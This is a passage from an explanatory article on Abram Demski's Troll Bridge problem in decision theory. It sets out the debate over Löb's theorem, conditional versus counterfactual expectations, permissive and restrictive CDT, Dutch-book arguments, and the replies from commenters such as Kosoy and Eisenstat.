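Sauer objected to the step where the agent has to have proved something good about crossing. An agent with probabilities doesn't need such a proof, because it might just believe, by some rule of thumb, that there is a 99% chance that crossing yields 10. Demski answered that proofs still constrain what an uncertain agent can believe. If PA proves C and the agent respects proofs, the 99% drops to zero.

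A later comment in the same thread challenged the assumption of omniscience. If □C means that PA proves C, a limited agent may not have found the proof, so it may still expect crossing to go well and cross deliberately. The bridge then holds, and □C → C fails. If □C instead means that the agent's own search finds a proof of C, the agent does lower its expectation for crossing, but a limited search finds only finitely many theorems, whereas Löb's theorem is about theories at least as strong as PA.

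Demski chose the second reading. PA can still prove things about the limited search, and he pointed to Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Roughly, suppose PA proves, for every large enough k, that a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then PA proves the statement for every large enough k. Eisenstat's 2015 example also works for an agent with a limited search.

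Demski warned that the bounded case needs extra assumptions, because a limited search is not generally guaranteed to find the right proof. He did not write out the argument for a limited Bayesian agent, so this part of *Troll Bridge* is plausible but unproven. If it is right, an agent with very little time to think may cross and collect the 10, and giving it more time makes it worse off.

### Is the agent's reasoning sane?

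Several commenters thought nothing was wrong with the agent. One restated the logical version: if I cross, I must have proved that my logic is consistent, which only inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge will blow up and I should stay. Demski admitted that this isn't obviously mad, and replied with an example from chess.

Suppose you can move your queen into danger in a way that forces checkmate in four moves. You reason that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle a four-move checkmate. You conclude that if you make the move, you will bungle the checkmate, so you shouldn't make it. Demski argues that you have to work out what a move leads to before you can call it stupid. Otherwise you may reject a good move only because it looks insane, even though your habit of avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

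The commenter was not convinced, and argued that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate should remember that sacrificing a queen usually fails. The commenter added that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made some bad moves, should expect to make more. Demski conceded both points and agreed that it can make sense to expect further mistakes after a move that looks stupid. But he maintained that the inference is wrong if the expected mistakes are the *only* reason the move looks stupid.

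Whether the bridge is a case of this depends on the agent. Demski allowed that the purely logical agent may have an independent reason to distrust crossing. It can't know that crossing is safe, and it never takes risks, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Even if it had some reason to suspect that crossing was stupid, that wouldn't justify certainty. Only the circular reasoning then supports its belief, and the objection that the agent is sane looks weak in this case.

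### Observers and choosers

Another commenter thought that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use this inference to decide what to do. In the commenter's view, the agent should consider only what its action causes. The consistency of its logic influences the action, but the action does not influence the consistency. Demski replied that this was the problem he was trying to point out.

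Another comment defended the agent by arguing that C is a theorem, so the agent is right about what kind of agent it is. Demski objected that the agent believes in the explosion, in some sense, only because it believes in it, and that agents who think this way do badly. He did not find it absurd in itself that doing something PA proves you won't do could make PA inconsistent.

One reader tested the ban on reasoning backwards from an action to its cause by considering a bridge that is safe exactly if there is a proof that it is safe. The ban would forbid the agent from reasoning "If I cross, I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is safe", which seems reasonable here. But the agent doesn't need that reasoning, because PA can prove that the bridge is safe without mentioning the agent's action. PA proves that if the bridge is provably safe, it is safe, and by Löb's theorem it therefore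 proves that the bridge is safe.

Demski compares the agent's error with a standard objection to EDT, the smoking lesion. In this problem, a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, faulty logic corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. Demski thinks the agent goes wrong in both cases because it evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed itself taking that action. He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he has never been satisfied with how the original is set up.

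He doesn't offer this as a proof that CDT is correct. He has defended EDT at length against similar criticisms, and says his defences cover the chess example but not the bridge.

### Is the troll fair?

If the troll may punish whatever an agent does, it can make any agent look foolish. One commenter suggested that an agent might count as crossing for a bad reason if it crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Suppose PA proves that crossing is bad (C) and an agent crosses anyway. Whatever its decision theory, it has crossed despite a proof, so the bridge blows up. C is therefore true if PA proves it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. Under this definition, the bridge blows up for every agent that crosses, including one that uses CDT.

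Demski answered that the definition assumes that agents should judge actions by proofs, which is the point in dispute. He wants the troll tailored to the theory being criticized, so that it is triggered by crossing for a reason that the theory's own supporters would call bad. If he had to define a bad reason in general, he would say that the agent crosses while expecting bad consequences by its own way of evaluating them, though he finds this ambiguous for something like the chicken rule. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) restates the problem similarly, with an omniscient troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that the expected value of crossing is positive.

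Demski also separates Troll Bridge from a problem that it resembles. A reinforcement learner learns from rewards by trial and error, and a simple one does no logical reasoning. If the troll punishes exploration, a learner that starts with a low opinion of crossing will never improve it, because it crosses only when it explores. But a learner that starts with a high enough opinion crosses from the beginning, is rewarded, and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he turns the difference into two tests of a real Troll Bridge:

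1. Crossing has to be impossible for the agent whatever its starting beliefs.
2. It must still seem that the agent could succeed by acting differently.

The ordinary learner's problem fails the first test. A harsher version has the troll also blow up the bridge unless a record of successful crossings justifies the attempt. No learner can then succeed, since it would need the record before its first crossing. This version passes the first test but fails the second, because the learner could do nothing differently. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares such a learner to someone who keeps their hand out of a fire that has burned them on every attempt. The troll that punishes everyone who crosses against a proof seems to fail the second test for the same reason.

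The probabilistic version passes both tests. The agent refuses to cross no matter how low a probability it assigns to its logic being faulty, and the troll would do nothing to an agent that crossed because it judged the odds to be good.

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory still call the problem unfair. They told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action controls whether PA is consistent, so the troll isn't punishing the agent for acting on a bad reason. He accepts that his case against their theory rests almost entirely on this question. They could defend the probabilistic agent in the same way, but then they would have to defend giving up a likely gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

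## From 2020 on: theories of counterfactuals proposed in answer

Anyone who thinks the probabilistic agent should cross has to reject some step of the proof. The natural candidate is the step where the agent, having proved that crossing yields −10, expects −10 from crossing and stays. EDT cannot avoid this step, because a conditional expectation has to follow whatever the agent has proved. An agent that chooses by counterfactual expectations can avoid it, but needs some other source for those expectations.

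In 2015, Eisenstat thought a theory of counterfactuals needed causal arrows between logical facts. He later concluded that it could do without them, and presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Demski writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he resisted this for a long time because he could not see what logical causality was or how anyone would find the correct counterfactuals. Eisenstat's answer was to treat counterfactuals as probability theory treats beliefs. The axioms of probability allow any probability of rain tomorrow, as long as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise allow almost any belief about what would happen and include only rules of coherence.

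### Permissive CDT

Demski calls the most liberal version permissive CDT. It adds a basic expression C(A|B) to the agent's language, meaning "if B were true, A would be true". (The statement labelled C in the earlier proofs is written "cross → −10" from here on.) The expression has one fixed axiom:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

The axiom requires that if B is true, anything that would be true given B is also true. It does not constrain cases where B is false.

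Suppose the agent believes that it would get 10 if it crossed, and PA then proves cross → −10. If the agent crosses, it gets 10 by the axiom and −10 by the theorem, so it doesn't cross. But the agent can consistently believe both that it won't cross and that it would get 10 if it did, so the proof need not lower the counterfactual expectation.

Permissive CDT always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, so the agent compares 10 for crossing with 0 for not crossing, and crosses even if it has a proof of cross → −10. Because it crosses for a good reason, the bridge holds. The proof no longer makes cross → −10 true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

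The theory also drops the chicken rule, because a counterfactual expectation exists even for an action with probability zero. It drops forced exploration too, since an agent that tried everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Instead, the agent experiments when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

The drawback of this freedom is that the axiom only tests beliefs about actions the agent takes. An agent that believes crossing would yield −10, and so never crosses, also satisfies it. Permissive CDT therefore allows an agent to cross but doesn't require it to.

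### A Dutch book against the gap

Demski's main objection is that a gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations can cost the agent money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski had argued that CDT, unlike EDT, is vulnerable to Dutch books, though he was unsure how persuasive this should be. He published a more careful version of the argument in October 2020.

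Suppose an agent at the bridge sometimes explores, and the troll punishes exploration. The agent thinks a deliberate crossing would have a 40% chance of yielding 10 and a 60% chance of yielding −10, so its counterfactual expectation for crossing is −2. It prefers to stay, which yields 0. But it still crosses 10% of the time through exploration, and the bridge explodes every time, so its conditional expectation for crossing is −10.

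1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays −2 − U if the agent crosses and nothing if it stays. The agent values this like any other bet on an uncertain event, using its conditional expectation: 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8. The bookmaker asks for 0.2, and the agent buys.
2. As part of the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.1. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it were to cross, it would expect U = −2, so the bet would pay 0. If it were to stay, the bet would also pay 0. Whichever action it considers, it prefers to sell.
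3. It has bought for 0.2 and sold for 0.1, so it has lost 0.1.

In general, the agent values the bet at the probability of the action times the size of the gap. If the gap has the opposite sign, the bookmaker reverses the bet. The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks.

A commenter doubted that the loss is certain when the agent's uncertainty comes from exploration. In this example, the agent chooses "stay and sell", and that choice goes through 90% of the time. In the other 10%, exploration overrides it, and the agent crosses with the bet still in hand. The bet then pays 8. On average the agent gains

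0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × (8 − 0.2) = 0.69,

so buying the bet was a good idea. The commenter added that without exploration, an agent with a fixed decision rule may simply know what it will do, in which case it assigns the other actions probability zero and the bookmaker can't sell it a bet on them.

Demski agreed that the argument covers only actions with positive probability, but thought that realistic agents seldom know exactly what they will do. A logical inductor, for instance, is uncertain about its own prices. He replied to the point about exploration that CDT is meant to advise every agent, including those that don't always follow its advice. The exploring agent may not lose money, but CDT still recommends buying the bet and then selling it back. This reply depends on judging a theory by its advice rather than by the results of an agent that runs it. The agent in the example comes out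 ahead, so the result is weaker than a standard Dutch book, which guarantees a loss.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, asked why an agent should worry about traders who could exploit it if its environment contains no such traders. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but said such arguments keep leading to properties that are attractive for other reasons.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) published a related argument against CDT in its usual causal sense. They describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book over time. Eisenstat had favoured something like permissive CDT, but Demski's argument eventually persuaded him to look for counterfactual expectations closer to the conditional ones.

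### Why not just use the conditional expectations?

The easiest way to close the gap is to compute counterfactuals from conditionals. The idea behind this, which Demski calls the inferential theory, is that an agent should reason about an action just as it reasons about new information. A Bayesian agent updates on the action, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom. This doesn't block any step of the Troll Bridge proof, which applies to agents that reason this way.

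Jessica Taylor, another researcher on logical decision theory, has proposed a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism. Demski says it resembles Eisenstat's subjective theory but also seems to include the inferential theory. The combination surprised him, because he thinks the two theories start from very different intuitions. They also lead to different answers on the bridge problem. Counterfactual nonrealism can block the proof in the same way as permissive CDT if it only denies that there is one correct set of counterfactuals, but the proof succeeds if the view also requires the agent to add its action to what it knows.

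### Agreement in fact, disagreement in the hypothetical

In April 2021, Demski proposed as a compromise that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in situations that actually arise. But the agent should not compute one from the other, so that they can differ inside a supposition.

In his example, an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Suppose that PA proves cross → −10. Then the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation stays at 10, so the agent crosses, the bridge holds, and the agent gets 10. A proof of cross → −10 would therefore not make the statement true, so Löb's theorem does not yield such a proof. Without the proof, nothing lowers the conditional expectation from 10. The difference between the expectations that blocks the proof exists only in a case that never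 occurs, so a bookmaker can't exploit it.

This agent can work out from its own code that it will cross. If it respects proofs, its conditional expectation for staying is then undefined, so the 0 for staying can only be a counterfactual expectation. The Dutch book still fails, because a bet that depends on staying is worthless to an agent that is sure it will cross. Demski had already granted that when an agent knows its action, his argument requires the two expectations to agree only for that action. Here that action is crossing, and both expectations for it are 10.

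Exploration would make the second conditional expectation well defined, but it can reopen the gap. Suppose the agent explores 2% of the time, half of those steps lead onto the bridge, and the troll punishes those crossings. The conditional expectation for crossing is then about 9.8, while a deliberate crossing yields 10.

Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations for crossing differ. He dismisses it because it would punish every agent that decides differently from EDT, and EDT doesn't cross, so no agent could cross safely. The case therefore fails his second test for a real Troll Bridge, that the agent could succeed by acting differently. The agent in his example would still do badly against this troll. A proof of cross → −10 would make the two expectations differ, the agent would cross anyway, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The proof's existence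 would make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent therefore crosses and gets −10, while an EDT agent doesn't cross and gets 0. The axiom would force the agent to give up its belief that crossing yields 10 only after the explosion.

### What permissive CDT fails to learn

The example assumes that the two expectations agree. Demski wants a theory, which he calls restrictive CDT, in which they come to agree as the agent learns from good feedback. It would do this by adding constraints to permissive CDT. The constraints must not force the expectations to be equal at all times, and in particular must not let a proof of cross → −10 determine what would happen if the agent crossed.

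He shows why permissive CDT is not enough with Newcomb's problem. A small box contains $1. A big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box ("one-box"), and nothing if it expects the agent to take both ("two-box"). The agent faces this repeatedly and uses a logical inductor, in which two hypotheses compete:

- The *physical* hypothesis treats the contents of the big box as fixed. If p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, then one-boxing would pay 10p and two-boxing would pay 1 + 10p.
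- The *logical* hypothesis holds that the prediction follows the choice. One-boxing would pay 10 and two-boxing would pay 1.

When the agent's choice is predictable, both hypotheses give the right payoff for the action it takes, so the outcome does little to distinguish them. Suppose instead that p is one half and that the physical hypothesis dominates the market. The one-boxing payoff then trades at 5 and the two-boxing payoff at 6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the first and sells the second. The agent one-boxes and finds $10.

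| Trader's position | Price before | Price after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the payoff of one-boxing | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Sells the payoff of two-boxing | 6 | 11 | −5 |

The trader was right about what happened but earns nothing. Market prices now reflect that the agent one-boxed, so under the physical hypothesis the big box was full and two-boxing would have paid 11. The agent never observes that payoff, so the price can stay at 11 forever. If the agent had two-boxed, the gain and loss would have been reversed. The physical hypothesis therefore survives, even though it was wrong each time about the action taken.

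Demski looked for a way for such a trader to profit and didn't find one, but he did not prove that every such trader fails. A commenter objected that the logical trader would win if the price for the action not taken stayed constant, and the two discussed how much the result depends on how traders place their orders.

Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's stubbornness by arguing that the agent might suspect the predictor rewards one-boxing only when it is done as an experiment. No experiment could refute that suspicion. Demski grants that the agent can't learn if the suspicion is true, but he doesn't want a rule that preserves it in every case. An agent that can't learn from one-boxing might also fail to learn the value of a 10-dollar bill by taking it.

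### Refundable bets

Demski sees two main ways to build restrictive CDT. One is to find further axioms for C(A|B) that let the logical hypothesis win while the agent still crosses the bridge. A natural axiom, for instance, would require that exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not A|B) holds. But each added piece of ordinary logic may bring back the trouble with actions the agent knows it won't take. If cross → −10 ever implied the matching counterfactual, the agent would again refuse to cross.

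The other way is to replace counterfactual bets with conditional bets that the market refunds if the condition is false. In the Newcomb example, the trader would get its money back on the two-boxing bet and keep the gain of 5. The logical hypothesis would then make money on every uncertain round and take over the market.

Ordinary conditional bets also work like this, but they fail at the bridge because they are built from two parts. A bet on "U = 10 if the agent crosses" combines a bet on "the agent crosses and U = 10" with a hedge that pays if the agent stays. Once PA proves cross → −10, the first part is worthless, and the conditional probability drops to zero. Demski therefore suggests a single contract that traders can't split. A holder who pays 60 cents for it gets $1 if the agent crosses and U = 10, nothing if the agent crosses and U is something else, and the 60 cents back if the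 agent stays. A trader who has seen the proof can bet against the contract, but profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If deliberate crossings keep succeeding, the price can stay high despite the proof.

The contract gives the agent no useful information about an action it is certain not to take, so this version probably still needs the chicken rule. Demski thinks the rule is harmless here. The proof depends on why the agent crossed, and one possible reason is now that the contracts priced crossing above staying. That is a good reason, so the bridge holds and the proof goes no further.

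Demski's proposal requires an unusual theory of conditional probability. Some philosophers reject the standard formula, a ratio of two probabilities, as a definition because it fails when the condition has probability zero, but as far as Demski knows, they accept it everywhere else. His contracts would depart from it even when the condition has positive probability. He called the idea "a huge hack". Like capping trades, it means that a proof no longer forces a price to move. Unlike capping trades, it exempts only the prices the agent uses to choose actions, and the agent's ordinary beliefs still follow proofs completely.

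### A troll for the new theory

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* was not satisfied with an agent that just believes crossing would yield 10, and asked how the agent was supposed to work out its counterfactuals. Once there is a method, a troll could target that method instead of PA. For example, if the agent derives its counterfactuals in some formal system X, the troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent.

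The purely logical proof then works with X in place of PA, as long as X can carry out the reasoning and Löb's theorem holds for X. The agent therefore doesn't cross the bridge.

Demski answered that the argument needs X to be about as strong as PA, whereas his axioms for counterfactuals are very weak. The commenter had anticipated this reply, arguing that if X escapes the argument because it lacks some rule that PA has, one could use a logic without that rule from the start and not need a separate system of counterfactuals. The commenter also argued that a learning system might come to follow such rules without anyone building them in.

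Demski called this a serious concern. An inductor that starts without any logic could come to believe something like PA and then fail at the bridge, and his own proposal could fail if the wrong traders start out rich. He said he was only widening the definition of rationality so that crossing is allowed, not blocking every such argument. To show that refusing is *irrational*, he would need counterfactual rules that contradict the proof, and he had none to offer.

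His safeguard is that the agent can learn. If its counterfactual and conditional expectations about crossing keep differing, a patient agent has a reason to cross and find out which is right, provided it doesn't fear a trap (an irreversible disaster). Such a crossing is a deliberate experiment, so a troll that punishes only bad reasons would let it succeed. The commenter replied that a learner can only learn to make inferences that we recognise as good, and that no one had yet identified a bad inference in the Troll Bridge proof. Demski suggested the step from "the agent will not both cross and get 10" to "it would not get 10 if it crossed". The commenter thought this merely restated the proposal to use counterfactuals. The proposal does seem to lack a method, but Demski still identified a specific step that an agent can refuse to take.

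### Agents that stop thinking or ignore proofs

Another commenter suggested keeping EDT and controlling what the agent thinks about. The agent could reason that it is generally sensible, conclude that crossing will probably go well, and stop there. This blocks the proof at its first use, because the agent never finds it. If the agent stops early and crosses safely, then cross → −10 is false of it, so it hasn't missed a truth about itself. The proof that a longer search would find is about an agent that searches longer.

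But the agent has to know when to stop searching for proofs. A short search that works at the bridge may be too short for other problems, and someone who sets the limit with the bridge in mind has already decided that crossing is right. The agent could instead complete the proof and then restore its earlier beliefs, but if it did this with every proof, it could never learn from a proof that an action is bad. To do it only with misleading proofs, the agent would need a way to recognise them, which is the problem a theory of counterfactuals is supposed to solve.

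Kosoy questioned whether an agent has to respect proofs. She co-developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis may describe only some features of the environment. If one of the agent's hypotheses is correct about the features it describes, the agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. Demski had written that the theory doesn't respect logic in the way needed for a meaningful solution to Troll Bridge. Kosoy asked for a concrete case where this would make an agent fail.

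Demski said he had none. He was claiming that it is hard to construct an interesting Troll Bridge for such an agent, since a troll that punishes exploration is a different and easier problem. He didn't want to argue that the agent is defective. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle the bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them from crossing. But a very capable learner presumably does some logical reasoning internally, and its success wouldn't explain how that reasoning avoids the proof. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be.

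### From proposal to theory

Demski opened his 2021 post by calling the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", but soon conceded that he should have put it more modestly, since the mathematics still had to work out. He had not constructed restrictive CDT, and he listed open questions about which axioms allow crossing, what an agent would learn under them, and whether it would want to keep the theory when designing a successor.

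A later commenter proposed a theory of logical counterfactuals meant to let an agent cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, though it had no account of learning. As outlined, counterfactual and conditional expectations agree if the agent explores and nothing in the environment treats exploratory actions differently from deliberate ones, but a troll that punishes exploration violates the second condition.
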